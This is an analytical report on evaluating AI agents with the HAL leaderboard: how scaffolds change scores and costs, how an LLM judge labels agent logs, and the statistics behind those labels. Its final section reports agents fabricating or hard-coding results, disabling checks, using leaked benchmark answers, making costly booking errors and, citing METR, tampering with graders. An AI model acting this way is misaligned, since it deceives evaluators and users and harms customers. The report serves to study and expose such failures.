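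### The ninefold cost example

To show how much scaffolds affect cost, Kapoor and colleagues compare two agents on Online Mind2Web. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much, and their accuracies were two points apart. But the agents differ in both model and scaffold, so this comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. The same leaderboard also includes GPT-5 in Browser-Use and Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct.

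| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% for $171 | 32.0% for $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |

With GPT-5, Browser-Use cost 4.3 times as much as SeeAct and was ten points less accurate. With Sonnet 4, it cost 6.4 times as much and was three points more accurate. The scaffold therefore accounts for most of the ninefold difference. The GPT-5 comparison would have been a better example because it changes only the scaffold and shows that a buyer can pay far more for a worse result.

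The table also shows why testing in one scaffold is not enough to determine which model is better. GPT-5 beats Sonnet 4 by almost six points in SeeAct but trails it by eight in Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues generalise that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. All four Claude configurations fit this pattern, as do OpenAI's reasoning models, which scored 10 to 13 points higher in SeeAct than in Browser-Use. GPT-4.1 is an exception, with 36.3% in Browser-Use and 30.3% in SeeAct, so a model's developer is not a reliable guide to which scaffold suits it.

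### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

In late November 2025, HAL's team published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. The model scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, nine points lower than the older Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team spent three days checking this, and on 3 December Kapoor posted the team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

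The post gives scores for four Claude models in both scaffolds. The exact Claude Code scores and costs below come from the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. All the scores are from automatic grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Cost in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 77.8% | $87.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62.2% | $68.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 46.7% | $65.58 |
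| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42.2% | $331.79 |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four models in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. It reproduced four fewer papers in Claude Code, a nine-point drop that could be chance, but Opus 4.5 reproduced 16 more. Anyone relying on CORE-Agent alone would have concluded that Anthropic's newer models were worse at reproducing research than the one they replaced.

Carlini also found errors in the grading. The benchmark's developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. This interval extended about five standard deviations on either side of the average. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the interval shrank to a single point, so the grader rejected correct answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions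 were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings.

The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. The final score was 95.5%, or 42 of the remaining 44 tasks. The published figures differ by one task, since 35 automatic passes plus eight corrections make 43. The figures would match if the removed task had been among the automatic passes. In the two failures, the agent could not resolve a conflict between software packages or did not identify the right results.

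The gap between CORE-Agent's 42% and the 77.8% is a better measure of the scaffold's effect than the gap between 42% and 95.5%. The 95.5% came after manual regrading, and the team reports no manual regrading of the CORE-Agent run.

The errors had gone unnoticed because early agents rarely got far enough to expose them. The best accuracy was about 20% when the benchmark came out, and with so few correct answers, a grader that wrongly rejected a few of them had little effect on the scores. Opus 4.5, by contrast, often reached the right result by a slightly different method than the developers expected.

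After declaring CORE-Bench solved, the team said it would open a second test set of different papers, reserved for agents that passed 80%. It also planned to test agents on reproducing real papers at a large scale. That may be harder than CORE-Bench, which includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and requires agents to reproduce only some of each paper's results.

Kapoor offers two possible explanations for the jump and does not choose between them. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If the 14-point gain for the older Sonnet 4 is real, tuning of the 4.5 models cannot be the full explanation. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test the second explanation directly.

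### Should every model use the same scaffold?

HAL's design relied on models and scaffolds being only loosely linked, so that one scaffold could compare many models fairly. The CORE-Bench result is strong evidence against this, because it shows that a score from a fixed scaffold partly measures how well the model suits that scaffold. HAL reported that Opus 4.5 could reproduce 42% of the papers, when a user with Claude Code could already get 78%. For a safety researcher measuring what a model can do, underestimating it in this way is more dangerous than overestimating it.

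But giving each model its best scaffold brings back a problem HAL was meant to solve, because a gap between two scores may come from the scaffolds instead of the models. Results from different years also no longer share a baseline. Moving every model to Claude Code would not have solved the problem either, since Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent.

Which score is more useful depends on the user. Someone buying a finished coding agent needs to know how well its model and scaffold work together, while a company building its own product needs to know how the model performs outside its developer's scaffold. Kapoor warns in his post that such companies may fall behind, because model developers can train their models to work with their own scaffolds and independent developers cannot.

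The team considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models and asking outside developers to submit good ones. It also called on AI companies to name the scaffold whenever they publish a score. Naming it takes little effort and would let readers see when two scores are not comparable, but they still would not know how either model would have done in the other's scaffold. Finding that out requires running every model in every scaffold, which multiplies the cost.

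### ShellBench: twelve models in five scaffolds

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran almost exactly this kind of grid in November 2026. It tested 12 models in Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi, which are called harnesses in the paper and would be called scaffolds in HAL. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or reconciling bills, set in folders with a median of 188 files. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could not run in an unmodified Hermes, so the results cover 59 of the 60 combinations of model and harness. They include 53,100 rollouts, more than twice as many as in the HAL paper.

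Overall, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% (Claude Code) to 45.2% (OpenClaw) across scaffolds. Koc and colleagues divided the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the scaffold, and a remainder, which covers chance and cases where a scaffold suits some models better than others.

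| Models compared | Due to model | Due to scaffold | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 that ran in every scaffold | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Five highest-scoring | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Three highest-scoring | 2% | 55% | 43% |

The last row repeats the calculation using the published scores of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose averages are only 1.1 points apart. The 95.7% is so high because the full comparison includes some very weak models. For a buyer choosing among the leaders, the scaffold would make more difference than the model.

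The scaffold can also reverse the order of the top two models. Astra led Fable by 4.3 points in Pi and trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The results only partly fit the idea that models do worse in a rival company's scaffold. In Claude Code, Astra and Sol each scored at least seven points below their own averages. But Fable scored highest in Hermes, not in Anthropic's own Claude Code, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and both DeepSeek models scored highest in Claude Code.

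In ShellBench, the best and worst scaffolds for a typical model were 6.2 points apart, far less than many of the gaps in HAL. All five ShellBench scaffolds are general-purpose tools that people already use, whereas HAL compared specialised research scaffolds with its own generalist scaffold, which barely worked for some models on SWE-bench. Some combinations of model and scaffold worked badly in ShellBench too. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, scored 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi, and almost 19% of its Claude Code runs left no files.

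Costs varied more than accuracy. An attempt cost an average of $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw. With Astra, OpenClaw cost more than three times as much as Pi ($1.94 against $0.60) and scored about three points lower.

ShellBench is not a neutral test of which scaffold is best. Its lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several other authors maintain OpenClaw, the scaffold that ranked first by 0.01 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in the comparison, also graded 90 of the 100 tasks, although it agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria.

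The ranking of the scaffolds also depends on the scoring rules. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a dinner and name the files that supported its choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Most of the rest failed because the agent left out a source. With Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the whole benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and spotting outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth.

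## How the logs are searched for behaviour

Changing a scaffold can change the score, but only the logs show what the agents did differently. HAL has far more logs than a research team could read, so Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read a sample of them and label particular kinds of behaviour.

### From a log to a label

The team searched the logs with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that was still in public alpha. They used 2,184 logs from the task-specific scaffolds on AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline. The main analysis excluded TAU-bench, whose scaffold contained leaked test examples, leaving 1,634 logs from 36 pairs of model and scaffold. Running twelve model configurations on the 143 tasks in the other three benchmarks should have produced 1,716 logs. The paper does not explain why 82 are missing, and their absence could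 bias the results if they came from runs that crashed.

The team first removed redundant records left by Weave, the logging software, and uploaded the cleaned logs to Docent along with each run's score. For each benchmark, they wrote simple questions, such as whether the agent had checked its answer. They then refined each question into a rubric, a written rule that a language model uses to decide whether a log shows a certain behaviour. On AssistantBench, the verification rubric applies if the agent "double-checks key results using an independent second source before finalizing". One agent met it by comparing a trail's reviews on Google, Yelp and AllTrails.

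Many of the rubrics became full decision trees in plain English. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes one from a later study, used to decide whether a failed airline task was the benchmark's fault. The judge first confirms that the run failed. It then checks whether the agent broke the airline's policy or ignored the customer's instructions, and stops if the agent did either. Otherwise, it looks for a faulty answer key, a conflict with the database or an ambiguous request.

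The team used GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, to apply HAL's rubrics to the logs. They checked some of the flagged logs by hand, downloaded the labels and compared them with the agents' scores.

A keyword search misses behaviour that agents express in unexpected words, although it would be cheaper than a model judge. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and missed clear refusals that contained none of them. Their model judges also made mistakes, sometimes starting to do the task in the log instead of grading it.

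### Six kinds of behaviour

HAL's rubrics cover six categories, with a separate definition for each benchmark.

| Category | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Claims success without the research to support the answer | Final code has syntax errors or includes ordinary text | `report.json` has wrong field names or data types |
| Tool failure | Repeats a failed browser action without adapting | Any error when calling a tool | Misuses a tool it was given |
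| Self-correction | Failed browser action works on the second or third try | Fixes a failed test or recovers from a tool error | Finds a file after a first search fails |
| Verification | Checks key results against a second source | Writes and passes a test of its own | Produces the required output files before writing its answers |
| Environmental barrier | Browser or scaffold crashes, leaving no final answer | Missing package or rate limit blocks a needed tool | Software conflict blocks progress |
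| Shortcut | Uses leaked answers or benchmark-specific tricks | Hard-codes values or uses leaked answers | Uses the answer key or weakens the task's rules |

The AssistantBench entry for instruction violations corrects what looks like a misprint in the published rubric, which flags answers "with all of the requisite retrieval". The rubric's example is an agent that said a bar had wheelchair access without checking any source, so "with" should probably be "without".

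The same label can refer to different behaviour on different benchmarks. On AssistantBench, verification means an extra check, while on CORE-Bench it means producing files that the task already requires. Comparing the two benchmarks' verification rates would therefore be a poor way to judge how careful the agents were.

### How accurate the labels are

Kapoor and colleagues checked three rubrics by hand and reported their precision, the share of flagged logs that people agreed were flagged correctly. Precision was 0.87 for instruction violations on AssistantBench (49 logs), 1.00 for verification on CORE-Bench (31 logs) and 0.94 for instruction violations on TAU-bench (36 logs). These results are good, but the samples are small. The true precision on CORE-Bench could be about 0.90 even though all 31 flags were correct.

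The paper's text names SciCode as one of the benchmarks checked, but its table lists TAU-bench instead. The main analysis leaves out TAU-bench, so people had checked only two of the 15 rubrics behind its published frequencies, and none of the SciCode rubrics.

For the AssistantBench rubric, the team also compared GPT-5's labels with those of Claude Sonnet 4. The two models' agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

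kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge flagged half the logs, they would agree on half of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on 91%. This agreement is useful evidence because GPT-5 was judging its own logs along with those of other models, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own output. It doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges made.

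HAL's team did not measure recall, the share of real cases that the judge finds, because it is much harder to establish that the judge missed nothing in a long log than to confirm a flag. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to also review a sample of unflagged logs, since this is the only way to find cases the judge missed.

Kirgis and colleagues measured recall using GPT-5 in Docent at the same reasoning effort. Their manual review found faults in 25 of the 50 TAU-bench Airline tasks, one more than the leaderboard's site lists. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25, for a recall of 0.92 but a precision of only 0.66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, with a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.73. The two models agreed in flagging at least six tasks that the reviewers considered sound, so their agreement did not rule out shared errors. The human labels are also uncertain,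 because the review started from an automated first pass and a separate team at Amazon reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

Other work from 2026 suggests that judges do better on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with human labels on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with the labels on specific checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled with instruction following, which required tracking every action through a long log. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge that assessed one small subgoal at a time reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 against a human rater, although the calculation counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 for detecting refusals, based on a single researcher's labels.

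A judge may also notice a problem that its rubric has no category for. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a company's food-ordering agent, whose automatic quality check caught two of nine recurring problems that people had found. In 220 later conversations, the judge's notes described 114 faults in the cart or the order confirmation. The judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no suitable category, and the quality check ignored those scores. None of HAL's six categories covers harmful actions, so its tables don't show how often they occurred.

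Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a group that includes members of HAL's team, wrote in 2026 that tools for inspecting logs "are not foolproof" and need evaluation themselves. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a useful reader of logs, because spotting one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps.

How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose of the search. Evaluators looking for a rare event, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms because people can check every flag. To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, they need to know how many flags are wrong and how many cases the judge missed.

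### What a reported frequency means

HAL's frequencies are the shares of logs that GPT-5 flagged, which may differ from the shares that really show the behaviour. In the later airline study, for example, GPT-5 flagged 70% of the tasks as faulty, while the reviewers found faults in 50%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Zhang and colleagues apply to model judges:

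true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of sound cases that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. GPT-5 left 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks unflagged, so its specificity was 0.52. The formula gives (0.70 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.52 − 1) = 0.50, which matches the reviewers' figure.

HAL's team cannot make this correction because they measured neither recall nor specificity. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged instruction violations in 67% of failed runs. If the measured precision of 0.87 applies to those runs, it correctly flagged about 58% of failed runs. If it also missed a fifth of the runs with real violations, the true rate of violations would be 73%.

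### What went wrong in failed runs

For the three types of failure, Kapoor and colleagues compared how often GPT-5 flagged failed and successful runs.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Instruction violation | 67.0% | 44.7% | 1.50 |
| AssistantBench | Tool failure | 32.1% | 24.5% | 1.31 |
| AssistantBench | Environmental barrier | 56.4% | 2.3% | 24.52 |
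| SciCode | Instruction violation | 10.5% | 0% | – |
| SciCode | Tool failure | 97.7% | 100% | 0.98 |
| SciCode | Environmental barrier | 43.8% | 28.0% | 1.56 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Instruction violation | 62.8% | 28.1% | 2.24 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Tool failure | 89.7% | 83.9% | 1.07 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Environmental barrier | 40.3% | 10.6% | 3.80 |

"Success" has a looser meaning here than on the leaderboard. So few agents solved a whole SciCode problem that the team counted a run as successful if it passed any part of one. On AssistantBench, a run had to score at least 0.75 to count as successful when the team analysed instruction violations, but only above zero when it analysed the other two behaviours.

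The table matches the paper's statement that agents violated an instruction in over 60% of failed runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. But GPT-5 also flagged 28.1% of the successful CORE-Bench runs for wrong field names or data types, even though the task requires the exact format. Nobody checked this rubric by hand, so it is unclear whether the scoring code accepted some deviations or GPT-5 flagged correct reports.

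Tool failures were common in both successful and failed runs, so a single tool failure is a poor sign that a run will fail. The paper says agents "almost never" finished a SciCode or CORE-Bench run without one. That is accurate for SciCode but too strong for CORE-Bench, where 10% of failed runs and 16% of successful ones had no flagged tool failure.

The paper reports environmental barriers in roughly 40% of failed runs, but the rate on AssistantBench is higher, at 56.4%. The ratio of 24.52 there is largely a result of the definition, because the rubric applies only when the agent gives no final answer, and such a run should score no points. The few successful runs that GPT-5 flagged may therefore be judging errors.

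### Self-correction and verification

For these two behaviours, the team reversed the comparison and measured how often agents succeeded with and without the flag. On CORE-Bench, 28.8% of runs with self-correction succeeded, about three times the 9.7% rate for runs without it.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Success with it | Success without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Self-correction | 75.6% | 51.6% | 1.47 |
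| AssistantBench | Verification | 76.7% | 55.3% | 1.39 |
| SciCode | Self-correction | 48.3% | 31.4% | 1.54 |
| SciCode | Verification | 50.2% | 26.9% | 1.87 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Self-correction | 28.8% | 9.7% | 2.97 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Verification | 30.0% | 26.5% | 1.13 |

According to the paper's text, self-correction made success between 1.5 and 4 times more likely, but the ratios in its table range from 1.47 to 2.97. For verification, the text reports an increase of 13% to 87%, which matches the table.

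The CORE-Bench ratio is also less certain than it looks. The leaderboard scores imply that about 26.5% of these runs succeeded. For that average to be so close to the 28.8% success rate of runs with self-correction, GPT-5 must have flagged self-correction in nearly 90% of the runs. Only about six of the remaining 65 or so runs succeeded, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.

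AssistantBench's success rates look too high for a benchmark on which the best agent scored 38.8%, because the team left out every run in which the agent declined to answer and applied the threshold of 0.75. Judging by the leaderboard scores, fewer than half of the runs can have remained in this comparison.

Some of the rubrics also define behaviours in ways that make a link with success likely. On SciCode, an agent gets the verification flag only if its code passes a test it wrote, and code that passes a test is more likely to be right. For self-correction, the runs without a flag include runs in which the agent never recovered from an error and runs in which it had nothing to correct. The ratio therefore doesn't compare agents that recovered from an error with agents that made the same error and didn't recover.

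### What the regression controls for

Stronger models may both verify their work more often and solve more tasks, so verified runs could succeed more often even if verification didn't help. Suppose a strong model solves 60% of tasks and verifies its answer in 80% of runs, a weak one solves 20% and verifies in 20%, and verification makes no difference to either. With 100 runs of each, 52% of the verified runs succeed and 28% of the others, a ratio of 1.86, which is almost the same as SciCode's.

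Kapoor and colleagues tried to separate such influences with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together relate to a yes-or-no outcome. It works with the odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

log(odds of success) = constant + benchmark + model + task + effect of the number of messages + effects of the five behaviours

The benchmark, model and task terms account for differences in model strength and task difficulty. The effect of each behaviour is then an odds ratio, which is the odds of success in runs with the behaviour divided by the odds in runs without it.

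| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 1.87 | 1.39 to 2.53 |
| Self-correction | 1.58 | 1.21 to 2.07 |
| Each 10 additional messages | 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 |
| Tool failure | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
| Environmental barrier | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.71 |
| Instruction violation | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.42 |

An odds ratio of 1.87 multiplies the odds of success by 1.87, which raises the probability of success by less than 87%. SciCode runs without verification succeeded 26.9% of the time, which is odds of 0.368. Multiplying by 1.87 gives odds of 0.688, or a probability of 40.8%, which is about 52% higher. If the starting probability were 50%, the same odds ratio would give 65.2%, which is 30% higher. The 87% in the paper's text comes from the SciCode success rates, and the regression's 1.87 matches it by coincidence.

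Each behaviour's confidence interval is for the odds of success, but the paper says that each interval includes a doubling or halving of the probability. Even for odds, the statement is wrong for instruction violations, whose whole interval is below one half.

Without the controls, the odds ratios for self-correction are 2.0 on SciCode, 2.9 on AssistantBench and 3.8 on CORE-Bench, all higher than the 1.58 from the regression. Differences between models and tasks therefore probably explain part of the original gap.

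### Why this is not causal evidence

The regression uses observational data, although its table is headed "Causal inference results". Nobody assigned some agents to verify their answers and others not to. An agent that is stuck may never have a plausible answer to verify. In that case, progress on the task would lead to verification, and this could appear in the regression as a benefit of verification.

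Controlling for the model and the task does not solve this problem, because the same model can make good progress on one attempt and little on another. The controls also don't remove the overlap between the rubrics and the scores, so a barrier that by definition leaves no final answer will still predict failure. In addition, the regression estimates a single effect of verification across all three benchmarks, even though verification means something different in each.

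Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether fixing a failure would have led to success or only exposed the next error. To find out, they would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and replay the run from there. For example, they could restore a crashed browser and see how often the agent then found the answer. They say this was beyond their computing budget. The later guidelines from Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

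Some experiments need no saved states. An evaluator could tell a random half of the agents to check their answers and compare the success rates, or remove a known barrier and run the benchmark again. Kirgis and colleagues describe how researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked.

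## What the logs revealed: shortcuts, costly mistakes and leaked answers

HAL publishes frequencies for five of the six behaviours in its rubrics. For the sixth, shortcuts, Kapoor and colleagues give examples but no rate, so readers cannot tell how much shortcuts raised the scores. The frequencies exclude the airline logs, which contained examples of harmful mistakes and revealed a fault in one of the scaffolds.

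### Invented and hard-coded results

Some agents on CORE-Bench Hard that could not rerun a paper's code found other ways to fill in the report. DeepSeek V3 ran into errors, edited the script and inserted values that Kapoor and colleagues describe as "taken from thin air". GPT-5 calculated results from the paper's data using a different method than the one specified. In one published log, o4-mini Low could not finish a set of simulations comparing scheduling programs, so it returned "the most plausible answers". It named one program as using the most energy and another as having the shortest waits, based on how such programs typically behave.

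o4-mini High gave up on running a paper's R scripts and planned to read the answers out of the source code. One question asked for the label on a chart, which it could find with a text search. Another asked which group of voters had the lowest value on a measure of news reading, which it proposed to estimate from chart titles.

Shortcuts probably raised scores most on questions with text answers or few options. A label copied from the code is probably right, because the code puts that label on the chart, and a guess between two programs has an even chance. An invented number, however, is unlikely to fall within the narrow range the grader accepts. The benchmark is meant to test whether the code still runs, and an agent that passes by a shortcut has not shown that it does.

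One SciCode problem asked for a grid of Chern numbers, whole numbers that physicists use to classify certain materials. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a function that returns a grid of zeros without calculating anything. In a quantum mechanics problem, the same model disabled a check on whether a solution fades at long distances and set the check's result to "true". DeepSeek V3 added a fallback that returns preset values.

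These examples had little effect on the leaderboard. In this scaffold, Gemini solved one of the 65 problems and DeepSeek V3 solved none. The code would do more harm in a laboratory, where a scientist would receive a grid of zeros with no error message.

### Finding an answer and using it

Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the benchmark's answer on Hugging Face or in a paper online. That is about 2% of the 396 attempts (12 runs of 33 questions). They describe three of the eight cases, each with a different outcome in the logs.

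In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the dog genome files that were most relevant in May 2020. It searched Google and clicked on a result that turned out to be a Hugging Face page from another benchmark's dataset, which contained a copy of the AssistantBench question. The agent noted that the page seemed to be a benchmark task, then searched for genome databases.

The second question asked for the closest place to eat to Harkness Memorial State Park in Connecticut that was still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. The same model found the question on Hugging Face with the answer "McDonald's" beside it. It recognised the dataset as a test for AI systems but still treated the answer as definitive, then planned a search to confirm the restaurant's opening hours.

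In the third case, GPT-4.1 looked for a paintball venue in Cologne within a ten-minute walk of a karting track. A summary of a research paper mentioned the right venue, but the agent found no address for it, could not confirm the distance, and submitted an empty answer.

At least two of the eight agents therefore went on without the leaked answer. Even if the other six all used it, they would account for only 1.5% of attempts, although each copied answer is worth three percentage points in a run of 33 questions. The paper's introduction says that "many agents" look up answers instead of solving the task, which is too strong a claim for eight cases. It also suggests that the agents went looking for the benchmark, but the dog genome agent came across it through an ordinary search. Nobody measured how many cases the model judge missed, though, so there may have been more than eight.

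Agents could also gain points on AssistantBench by guessing, because the score does not distinguish a lucky guess from a researched answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found snowfall figures for only some years of a ten-year period and presented them as covering all ten. o4-mini Low could not open a review site and answered from "external knowledge". GPT-4.1 was asked which of three trading cards had lost the most value and chose one without finding another's highest price. The card it chose had fallen from $60 to $2.74, so the answer may well have been right.

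### Mistakes that cost different amounts

A failed task scores zero no matter what the agent did. In the airline logs, Kapoor and colleagues found eight examples of failures that would have cost someone money.

| Model | What should have happened | What the agent did | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $100 refund for a delay | Refunded $200 | Airline |
| GPT-5 | $50 charge for an extra bag | Charged nothing | Airline |
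| GPT-5 | Payment by the correct method | Used the wrong one | Customer |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Payment by the correct card | Used the wrong card and could not reverse it | Customer |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | Booking within a $1,000 budget | Charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method | Customer |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Return flights kept in economy | Moved every flight to business class | Customer |
| o4-mini Low | Cheapest economy flight | Booked business class | Customer |
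| DeepSeek V3 | Return flight from Seattle | Booked it from San Francisco | Customer |

An agent that had declined all eight requests would have received the same score. The difference matters to anyone deploying an agent, who can estimate it as an expected loss:

expected loss per request = sum over all kinds of failure of (probability × cost)

Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests and complete 50 correctly. When they fail, they either pass the customer to a staff member, which costs $5, or charge the wrong amount or card, which costs $300 to fix. These figures are invented.

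| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 50 | 50 |
| Passed to staff | 48 | 30 |
| Wrong charge | 2 | 20 |
| Total loss | $840 | $6,150 |
| Expected loss per request | $8.40 | $61.50 |

Both agents have an accuracy of 50%, but B loses more than seven times as much. If B made the same mix of mistakes, it would have to complete at least 94 of the 100 requests correctly to lose less than A. A leaderboard could not publish one loss figure that applies to everybody, because a wrong charge costs some businesses more than others. It could publish the number of harmful actions next to the accuracy and let readers apply their own costs. Princeton University has since added safety to its reliability measures.

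All eight examples come from the scaffold that had shown agents some of the test tasks, which is why the team threw out its accuracy results. The examples still show that agents with these tools and rules can take such actions, and that these actions are not visible in a pass-or-fail score. We can't tell from them how often agents would make the same mistakes with a clean scaffold, or which model is safest. The leaked examples may have prevented some errors by giving agents the right procedure, or caused others if an agent copied details from one customer's case into another's. Some errors may also depend on faulty tasks, since about half of the airline tasks have problems.

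Kapoor and colleagues write that agents "often" take actions that would be catastrophic in real use, but the paper gives no rate to support "often". The $2,010 charge is serious, but a missed $50 bag fee is not catastrophic.

### The leak in the airline test

TAU-bench's official scaffold loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test. Using worked examples would otherwise have been legitimate, and the HAL team had no obvious reason to suspect an official file with "few_shot" in its name.

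The team spent about $1,000 running its evaluations with this scaffold, more than the $897 total for the 14 airline runs it eventually published. It searched the logs with Docent only after that, and found that the file contained tasks from the test set.

The team discarded every accuracy result. It could perhaps have dropped only the leaked tasks, since the examples would have been legitimate help on the others. But there were just 50 tasks, and about half were faulty, so very few would have remained.

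Kapoor and colleagues argue that an evaluator who looked only at final scores would never have caught the leak. That is probably true, but anyone could also have found it before the first run, with almost no effort, by comparing the example file with the test tasks. The log search was valuable because it found a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

Princeton University's site later added another airline scaffold, TAU-bench Tool Calling. With it, o4-mini High scored 56.0%, which ties for first place, at a cost of $11.36. With the generalist scaffold, the same model scored 18.0% at a cost of $20.57.

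### When declining to answer counted as a mistake

AssistantBench's instructions conflicted with those of the Browser-Use scaffold. As a result, when some agents abstained, the grader treated their explanations as answers and marked them wrong.

In one log, the agent had to find the smallest house with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms sold on Prince Edward Island between June 2022 and May 2024. It found one of 784 square feet, but the listings were dated May 2025. On the last of its 20 steps, it marked the attempt as unsuccessful and described the house, the date problem and the sites that had blocked it. The grader scored this careful and honest reply as a wrong answer.

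Kapoor and colleagues say the conflict reduced both accuracy and precision, which is the average score on the questions an agent answers. Mistaking an abstention for an answer does lower precision, but it should not lower accuracy, because the question scores zero either way. If an agent answers 20 of the 33 questions, gets 10 right and abstains on the other 13, its precision is 50% and its accuracy is 30%. If the grader then mistakes five of the abstentions for answers, precision falls to 40% and accuracy stays at 30%.

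The instruction not to guess can lower accuracy, though, as it did when Claude Opus 4.1 withheld answers it had found. An agent that ignored the instruction would have scored better, because a wrong answer cost no more than an empty one. A scoring rule can remove this incentive by subtracting a penalty *c* for each wrong answer. If an agent has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score from answering = *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*)

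This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). The agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, and more than 75% sure if the penalty is three points. AssistantBench's accuracy score has no penalty, so even a wild guess is worth making.

### Other evaluators' findings

Other evaluators have found the same problems, some on a larger scale. The US standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, used a language model to search its old transcripts. It found agents that had looked up solutions to cybersecurity challenges online and others that had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. As in HAL, agents found answers online in only a handful of cases on the one cybersecurity benchmark for which NIST gives counts.

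Even when few cases are detected, the effect on scores may not be small. NIST describes a test in which the company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, and their performance on the affected benchmarks fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

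How much of the scoring an agent can see also matters. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, cites 2025 tests by the research organisation METR in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both on HAL's leaderboard, tampered with their graders. On certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function, it tampered in every attempt. HAL's harness keeps the answer key outside the agent's environment, which may be one reason the examples in HAL's logs are milder.

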